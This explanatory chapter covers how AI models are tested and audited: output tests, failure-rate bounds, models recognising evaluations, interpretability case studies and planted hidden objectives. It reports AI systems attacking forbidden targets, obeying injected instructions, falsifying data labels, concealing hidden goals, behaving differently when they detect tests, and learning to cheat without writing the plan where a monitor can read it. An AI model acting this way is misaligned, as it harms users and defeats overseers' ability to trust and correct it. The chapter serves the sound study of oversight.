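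The 86% overstates the model's skill, because when the model didn't name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets cause. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would be right about 67% of the time and beat the human researchers. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model scored 57%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and the researchers scored 21%, somewhat above it.

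Forecasting would be harder in practice, because a developer has no list of eight possibilities that includes the right answer. But Ye and colleagues selected for surprising effects, so people may do better with ordinary datasets. The researchers also searched for datasets with side effects, so the number they found doesn't show how common such effects are in the data developers normally use.

Some effects were more reliable than others. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. Among datasets whose effects no automated forecaster had guessed correctly, the share fell to 53%. Some effects disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same data again, so even someone with a perfect understanding of the data couldn't forecast every run. Many of the effects were also modest.

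Another approach uses the model's activations instead of anyone's reading of the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the untrained-on model over the candidate dataset and average its activations at the last token of each example. They then add this average, h, to the model's activations a while it answers test questions:

new activations = a + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the push makes the model mention pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, the method predicts that fine-tuning on the dataset will have a similar effect. The method involves no training, and for Qwen3-14B it took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning.

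Wang and colleagues tried it on data that carried hidden preferences but had passed screening by people and language models. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, both failed to detect any of the preferences. The activation method did better, with mixed accuracy:

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
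| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but badly underestimated the size of the change. For New York City, it got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so the method apparently missed an effect of fine-tuning that doesn't depend on the hidden preference.

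Even the good forecasts need some caution. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and used the best result as their prediction. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which value will turn out best.

They also tested for unsafe answers. Before fine-tuning, 40.75% of Qwen3-14B's responses to attack prompts were unsafe. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 45.4% (the method predicted 44.85%), while fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 47.85% (the method predicted 45.05%). Someone judging the two datasets by how dangerous the code looked would have wrongly expected the insecure code to produce more unsafe answers.

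## Testing a model by its outputs alone

It is often hard to predict what a model will do by inspecting the dataset it will be trained on. Once the model exists, though, anyone with access can give it inputs and observe its outputs. Output testing judges a model only by those outputs, which for an agent include the commands it issues as well as the text it writes.

Testing a model by its outputs works even if nobody can follow its internal computation. People can read a single output, collect thousands more, and repeat the same input to see how much the response varies. They can also change one detail of the input to see whether it affects the output.

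Testing a model by its outputs alone is much like the way biologists study animals. In *Machine Behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) call for a research field that studies machines this way, because controlling what AI systems do requires understanding how they behave. Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares the researchers to field biologists watching birds flock, and suggests they could study a news-ranking algorithm or a fleet of self-driving cars. According to Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, standard benchmarks are very useful for comparing algorithms but too narrow to provide the information society needs.

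Models are in some ways easier to study than animals, because a tester can put the same question to a model 10,000 times, starting from an identical state each time. But Rahwan doesn't propose studying outputs alone. The programme borrows four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked about a behaviour's function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history. The questions about mechanism and development are hard to answer from outputs alone.

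### What testers can learn from outputs

The simplest method is a held-out test, like the earlier test of the parcel sorter on fresh examples. The test examples should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

OpenAI tried to make a test of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, resemble real work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document released with the model, describes 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's own past use. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, chance alone would give this gap a standard deviation of about 10, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be luck. However, the monitor also read the models'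 written reasoning, so the test didn't rely on outputs alone.

A held-out test gives a failure rate without showing what in the input causes the failures. To find the cause, testers use pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, to find out whether the parcel sorter uses the red label, a tester can show it the same parcel with and without the label. If the answer changes, the tester knows that the sorter uses the label without having to look up a and b.

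The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The wording had a large effect, but this comparison can't show why Astra ignored it in those two runs.

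Stress tests for agents can go beyond the corrupted photographs that D'Amour and colleagues used. In one OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a message board. Posts on the board encouraged it to do things like reveal private information. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% doesn't estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

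Developers also use models to run stress tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had investigator models run about 3,200 sessions based on roughly 1,600 scenarios, and another model scored the results. The model's *System Card* (2026) cautions that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the tests on an earlier model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

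### Answers that anyone can check

For some tasks, users don't need to trust the model. If a model says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, whether the model calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed.

Proof checkers extend this to much harder problems. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker, a conventional program, accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The checker doesn't need to know how to find the proof. Even if only one in 1,000 of a model's attempts succeeds, the user can discard the other 999. Nobody can predict which attempt will work, so finding a proof takes more computing time, but the accepted proof is no less reliable.

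The case for relying on outputs alone is strongest when they can be checked automatically. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists and checks only that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass, so the check also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. For a summary or a medical diagnosis, there is usually no quick check of this kind.

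Checking an agent's answer also doesn't show how the agent got it. In ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, an agent must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a particular target. OpenAI picked the hardest problems and put a second flag in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. A check that looked only for a flag could have rewarded an agent for breaking into the wrong system. In these hand-picked cases, without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

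### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Medicine has no proof checker, but doctors can follow patients and count how often a model was right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that this validation matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible but wrong theories about why a treatment should work. London therefore wants evidence that a system is accurate for the job doctors will give it.

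In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) argue that available explanations of single decisions aren't good enough to rely on. A heat map, a common kind of explanation, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. A highlighted part of a lung contains many features, and the map doesn't show which one mattered, so a doctor who assumes the model noticed the same sign of pneumonia they did may be wrong. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead, though they think explanations can help developers find faults.

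Cynthia Rudin also distrusts such explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues for models that people can read directly. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, and any other explanation must sometimes be wrong.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information about a person, and its formula is secret. Rudin describes a short list of rules, using only age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. If a clerk enters the wrong number of offences, a defendant who has the short list can spot the mistake and work out the correct result. That is much harder with COMPAS,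 and its average accuracy doesn't help a defendant whose score is wrong.

A defender of London's view can reply that a readable rule may still rest on a coincidence, and that people may trust it too much because it sounds sensible. Rudin can answer that people at least have a chance of noticing the problem. Her position seems the stronger one when a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, because users gain a way to catch errors without losing accuracy. She argues that readable models are often as accurate for data in tables with meaningful columns, but nobody has built a fully readable model that can do what a large language model does. If the opaque model is more accurate, a patient might reasonably prefer it.

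London's and Ghassemi's position depends on whether the validation covers the conditions in which the model will be used. A hospital whose camera was unfamiliar to D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks could have tested them on its own photographs to find out which versions worked, without needing any explanation, but only if it had thought to do so. A model can also give right answers for wrong reasons that the test never reveals.

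### What a test with no failures can show

The probability that a model with failure rate p passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^3000. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.001, or 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, so if a model passes them all, statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

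At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require the model to pass about 3 million tests without failing. The true rate could be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. A model that failed once in 10,000 uses would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found a fairly rare failure in Astra by running many trials. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo ran the same task 100 times with Sol and found 36 falsifications. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of finding none.

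Apollo then added an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The upper bound on the failure rate for this version of the task is therefore 0.015%, or 150 failures per million runs. At the original rate, Apollo would have expected about 34 failures. The explanation evidently changed Astra's behaviour, although part of the effect may have come from drawing attention to the labels.

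The bound rests on the same assumptions as Hoeffding's inequality, including that the tests are independent, so 3,000 variants of one scenario may be little more informative than a few dozen. Attackers also choose their inputs, which may look nothing like those in the test. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

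### When test results don't carry over

Running more tests cannot correct for distribution shift. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks came from its own staff, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use because outside customers give the model different work.

A model's behaviour can also depend on an input so rare that ordinary tests never include it, such as a planted trigger phrase. The 3/n bound still holds for the failure rate across all inputs of the tested kind, but anyone who knows the trigger can produce the failure every time.

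Even the absence of a test could set off the behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. They warn that such tests could miss a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught. OpenAI gives the example of a model working with sensitive data, which might conclude that nobody will record its actions.

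Recognising tests could raise the bound a lot. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests show how it would behave in use, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results can't bound its failure rate in use.

### How often models recognise tests

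One way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Another is to show it a real transcript and a synthetic copy of the same task and ask which is real, in which case guessing would be right 50% of the time. Recent system cards give quite different figures for the two:

| Model | What testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions a test in Apollo's scenarios, at the highest reasoning setting | 50.6% |
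| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions a test in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentions a test in the same coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mentions a test in the UK institute's sabotage scenarios | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tells real transcripts from synthetic copies when asked | 95% |

Opus 5 rarely mentioned being tested, which the institute attributes mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic. When asked, however, the model was very good at telling real work from an imitation. The institute also warns that models may recognise a test and act on that knowledge without writing it down.

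Anthropic had already found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the model before it, even though it could often tell them apart from real use. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes this finding and predicts that later Opus models will get better at recognising tests while mentioning it less. Opus 5 fits that prediction, although more realistic scenarios could also explain why it rarely mentions tests.

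Recognition scores also depend on how testers prompt the model. In Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the institute reports that an early version of the model could tell real transcripts from synthetic ones 79% of the time. By July, the institute had better prompts for drawing out this ability and measured 86% for the released version. A low score may therefore mean only that testers haven't found the right prompt.

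### Does recognition change behaviour?

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it then acts differently, and the evidence that it does is mixed. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on similar prompts that weren't. It then used the difference between the two sets of activations to suppress the model's internal signs of recognition in 200 scenarios. Misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, rose moderately.

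But suppressing unrelated differences, such as whether a train is arriving or leaving, had a smaller effect in the same direction. The procedure also made the model's writing worse, so some of the increase may come from damage to the model. Anthropic concludes only tentatively that recognising tests may make Opus 4.8 somewhat more honest and thorough. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but Anthropic reports only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

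Astra's perfect record on the forbidden flag is more sharply disputed. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the situation is contrived and easy to recognise, and points out that Astra often reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI says this reasoning seemed to be mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, which isn't the same as spotting the trap.

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from cases where Astra openly recognised a test, but it doesn't rule out that Astra recognised tests without saying so. Apollo, which saw many mentions of testing and had only three days to test Astra, believes the low rates of misbehaviour in its own scenarios aren't substantial evidence about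 Astra's alignment either way.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking challenges might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. However, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. The institute is running further experiments to measure how much believing an environment is simulated affects Astra's actions.

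In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because of this problem. The suite included opportunities for blackmail. In the passage Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often mentioned being in a test and that the suite consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios, so it didn't trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

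One remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI summarises tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent and runs them in its simulated environment. If a model still recognises the test, it must be reacting to the simulation, since the task is genuine. To check its own coding simulation, OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real ending from a pair. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, while a mixture of models did so in 0.76% of the original conversations.

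## Examining how a model reached an answer

Even a perfectly realistic test shows only what a model does. A model can answer every test case correctly for a reason that stops holding once people start to use it. Finding such a reason requires examining how the model reaches its answers, through either its internal computation or the reasoning it writes down.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

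In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

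The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the project had also produced a less accurate model made of readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

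Testing a model on held-out patients can't expose this problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% will do well on the test, because the held-out patients also went to intensive care. If a hospital relies on that prediction and sends such patients home, 25% of them will die. The prediction was accurate only because doctors were sending these patients to intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

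Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned it because the pattern was in the data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They worried more about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

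Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. It calculates

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a graph of how one piece of information, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair. With 46 single terms and 10 pairs, a doctor can look through the whole model. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a large collection of decision trees. The model also learned a graph in which asthma lowers the predicted risk, and a doctor can delete or redraw that graph.

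But being able to read a model isn't always enough to judge it. The same model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would have had to investigate further to find out.

### A tag in the corner of the photograph

An image classifier has no list of named inputs to read through. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Their performance at recognising horses was measured by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the photographs with horses above the rest. The network scored 81.60% and the older classifier 80.45%, a difference that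 wasn't statistically significant.

To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers started with its score for an image and passed the score back through the model's calculations, dividing it among the pixels so that

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

where f(x) is the score for image x and Rₚ is the share that pixel p receives. For the parcel sorter with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a parcel with both features scores 1, and this kind of division gives 0.9 to the label and 0.1 to the box. The sorter with the weights the other way round gives that parcel the same score but divides it differently. The method can therefore distinguish two models that agree on every example in the records.

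The deep network's most important pixels were on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed this in almost a decade. The test photographs came from the same collection, tags included, so the classifier's test score did not reveal the problem.

The researchers then edited some images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it called the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network. The older classifier would probably have missed many horses in ordinary use, where photographs don't have this tag. It also recognised boats largely by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

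The deep network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they went through heat maps by hand. Studying heat maps one at a time takes a lot of expert work, so they wrote a program that groups similar ones. With it, they found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added at the edges of the image to make it square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's answers.

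### X-rays from two different sources

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive examples came from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly taken from scientific publications and websites, and the negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate positive from negative examples perfectly by using any consistent difference between the two collections, even one with no medical relevance.

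The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative examples came from the same region, had a similar problem when tested on the first set. Simpler models didn't close the gap.

Here an output test on images from elsewhere revealed that something was wrong, but not what it was. Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs roughly as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed side markers as well.

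DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. With natural logarithms, the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. The researchers also made 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

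DeGrave explains in the University of Washington's account of the work (Allen School, 2021) that such a model often works only in the hospital where it was developed, and that its failures elsewhere could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. He thought doctors rarely or never used these models on patients, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

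Testing at other hospitals might not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If men had COVID-19 more often than women everywhere, a model could score better than chance just by recognising men. That might not bother someone who cares only about accuracy, but a doctor who already knows the patient is a man would be counting the same evidence twice. If being a man doubles the odds of infection, the doctor would double them once for the patient's sex and again for the X-ray result, even though the model had used no information from the lungs.

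Researchers can sometimes find a shortcut by examining the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one kind of irrelevant difference between positive and negative X-rays. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can find only the differences that someone has thought to build a detector for.

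In both the horse and the X-ray cases, the researchers confirmed the cause by changing one detail of an image and checking the model's output. Anyone could have run this test without a heat map, but they would have needed a reason to suspect the tag or the side marker. The heat maps helped mainly by suggesting which detail to change.

### Tracing a calculation inside a language model

A heat map shows which parts of an input mattered, but not what the model did with them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

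A single unit in the network usually has several unrelated functions, so the researchers couldn't tell what it was doing by looking at it directly. They trained a replacement model to imitate much of the original's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the intention to name a capital. For a particular prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer, removed the weak links, and drew the rest as a diagram.

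The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed the corresponding activity in the original model. For example, Claude correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude identified the state as an intermediate step, although the diagram also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

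Researchers used the same method to study how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another path computed only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it is not the calculation the researchers had found. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. On this account, the explanation need not match the calculation, so a model can describe its method wrongly without trying to mislead.

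The tracing also showed, unexpectedly, that the features that handle 6 plus 9 were active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998. If later training damaged the features for 6 plus 9, a developer who knew about this connection would have reason to check references as well as arithmetic.

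A doctor might also want to trace how a model reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't mention the condition. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis. The researchers warn that this was a textbook case and that tools for tracing answers don't make it safe to rely on a model's medical answers without an expert.

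### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Where the replacement model doesn't match the original, they add a correction term that nobody can interpret.

The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why the model drew information from one word and not another. This omission is serious because Baherwani and colleagues found that changes in attention patterns accounted for most of the sudden improvements they studied.

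Some of the checks are weaker than they look. To test a diagram, Lindsey and colleagues change some of the model's activity and hold it fixed up to a certain layer of the network. Within those layers, the features have to respond as the diagram predicts, so agreement there isn't evidence that the diagram is right. The researchers put most weight on whether the model's final answer changes as expected, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

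Incomplete coverage matters most to someone who wants to show that a model *isn't* doing something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and uses a method that would detect it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

A positive result from the same method would settle the question, so tools like these are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

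### Models with a planted secret

To test auditing methods, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues made one, which Lindsey and colleagues later examined. Its training text included descriptions of a fictional study about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. According to these descriptions, reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes that include chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

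Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of these biases but not others. It began to act on the others too, so it had apparently learned a general strategy of producing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning the biases, and it did not reveal why it acted this way when asked.

Someone who tested only this model's outputs would have noticed odd behaviour. It recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, and after listing top law schools it reminded the user to call the emergency services if they ever witnessed a crime. But these oddities don't obviously have the same cause.

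Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases from the fictional study. It was active on all 100 short prompts they tried in the format of a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one of the same 100, so the model had evidently come to associate the biases with its role as an assistant. The researchers found several related features and suppressed them as a group:

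| Behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an extra verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning the emergency services after the law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote after the law schools | 56% | 0% |

Features for ordinary cooking contributed more to the chocolate answer than the bias features did, probably because the researchers had trained the model directly on chocolate recipes, which had made that answer habitual. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

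This shows that internal tools can connect behaviours that look unrelated from outside. But Lindsey and colleagues knew in advance what kind of goal the model had, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would discover such a secret without knowing what to look for. A fairer experiment would give auditors models with behaviours unknown to them and compare how many of those behaviours they identify with and without access to the internals.

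*AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for evaluating auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. Part of its procedure rewrites answers that would reveal the behaviour. Each rewritten answer must start with a fixed piece of text, continue harmlessly from there, and avoid even indirect hints, changing the subject completely if necessary. Hidden behaviour in a model trained on such answers should be hard to detect by asking the model directly, or even by writing the first few words of a confession and letting the model finish it.

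Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise by accident. Researchers train planted behaviours deliberately and often strongly, which could leave clearer traces in the model. But a model with an accidental behaviour may not have been trained to conceal it, so a simple question might reveal it.

### Does written reasoning match the computation?

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than tracing its internal computation, but the addition example shows that the two can differ. Lindsey and colleagues compared the written reasoning with the internal computation on three mathematical problems, and the results varied between problems.

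When Claude needed the square root of 64 to solve a problem, it wrote 8, and the diagram showed it calculating this. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote a value, but the researchers found no sign that it had calculated it. Claude may have guessed, though their tools could also have missed the calculation.

In the third problem, Claude again had to find this cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the diagram, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. The correct cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

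Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the answer that the user suggested. Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but always reached the correct one in the square root problem. Any one of the cosine answers would have looked normal on its own. The researchers note that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they might find. They also couldn't explain why Claude used the hint, because that depends on attention.

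Three problems are too few to show how often this happens with reasoning that matters, which is what an overseer needs to know. They do show that a model can write fluent, plausible working whether it calculated the answer, guessed it or took it from the user.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

How developers train a model affects how useful its written reasoning is as evidence of how it reached an answer. The simplest approach is to reward the model whenever its final answer is correct. The alternative is to have a person or another model judge each reasoning step and to reward the correct ones.

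Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, so a reward for correct answers strengthens the method. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. A judge who looked at the steps would have rejected the method the first time. This is another example of underspecification, and rewarding correct steps helps rule out the wrong methods. It takes more work, because someone has to judge every step.

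However, rewarding steps encourages valid reasoning, which is not necessarily faithful to what the model did. A judge of steps would approve Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, since every line is correct. It would reject the invented cosine only if it calculated the cosine too. For a sum or a proof, validity may be all the user needs. But an overseer can't tell from valid steps whether the user's opinion influenced the answer.

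Rewards can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. For example, a model might earn an average reward of 0.6 for doing a programming task honestly and a reward of 1 for cheating. The developer might then add a monitor that reads the reasoning and subtracts 0.5 whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
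| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but silent cheating is the most rewarding. If training teaches the model to cheat silently, the monitor's results will show a great improvement even though the model cheats as much as ever. Before the developer added the penalty, the monitor would have caught the cheating.

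This outcome isn't inevitable. Training can only strengthen silent cheating if the model sometimes tries it. Some forms of cheating may also be too complicated to carry out without a written plan, so the penalty could reduce them. But when developers penalised the model with the planted secret for mentioning the reward models' biases, it kept acting on them without saying why.

Differences in how much models write down also make them harder to compare. A monitor like the one in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks can count a deleted file whatever the model writes. But when the evidence of misbehaviour is mainly in the reasoning, a lower count could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it reveals less. To tell which, a developer needs to measure how much the reasoning reveals, for example by planting hints that change a model's answers and counting how often it mentions them.

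### Training models to explain themselves

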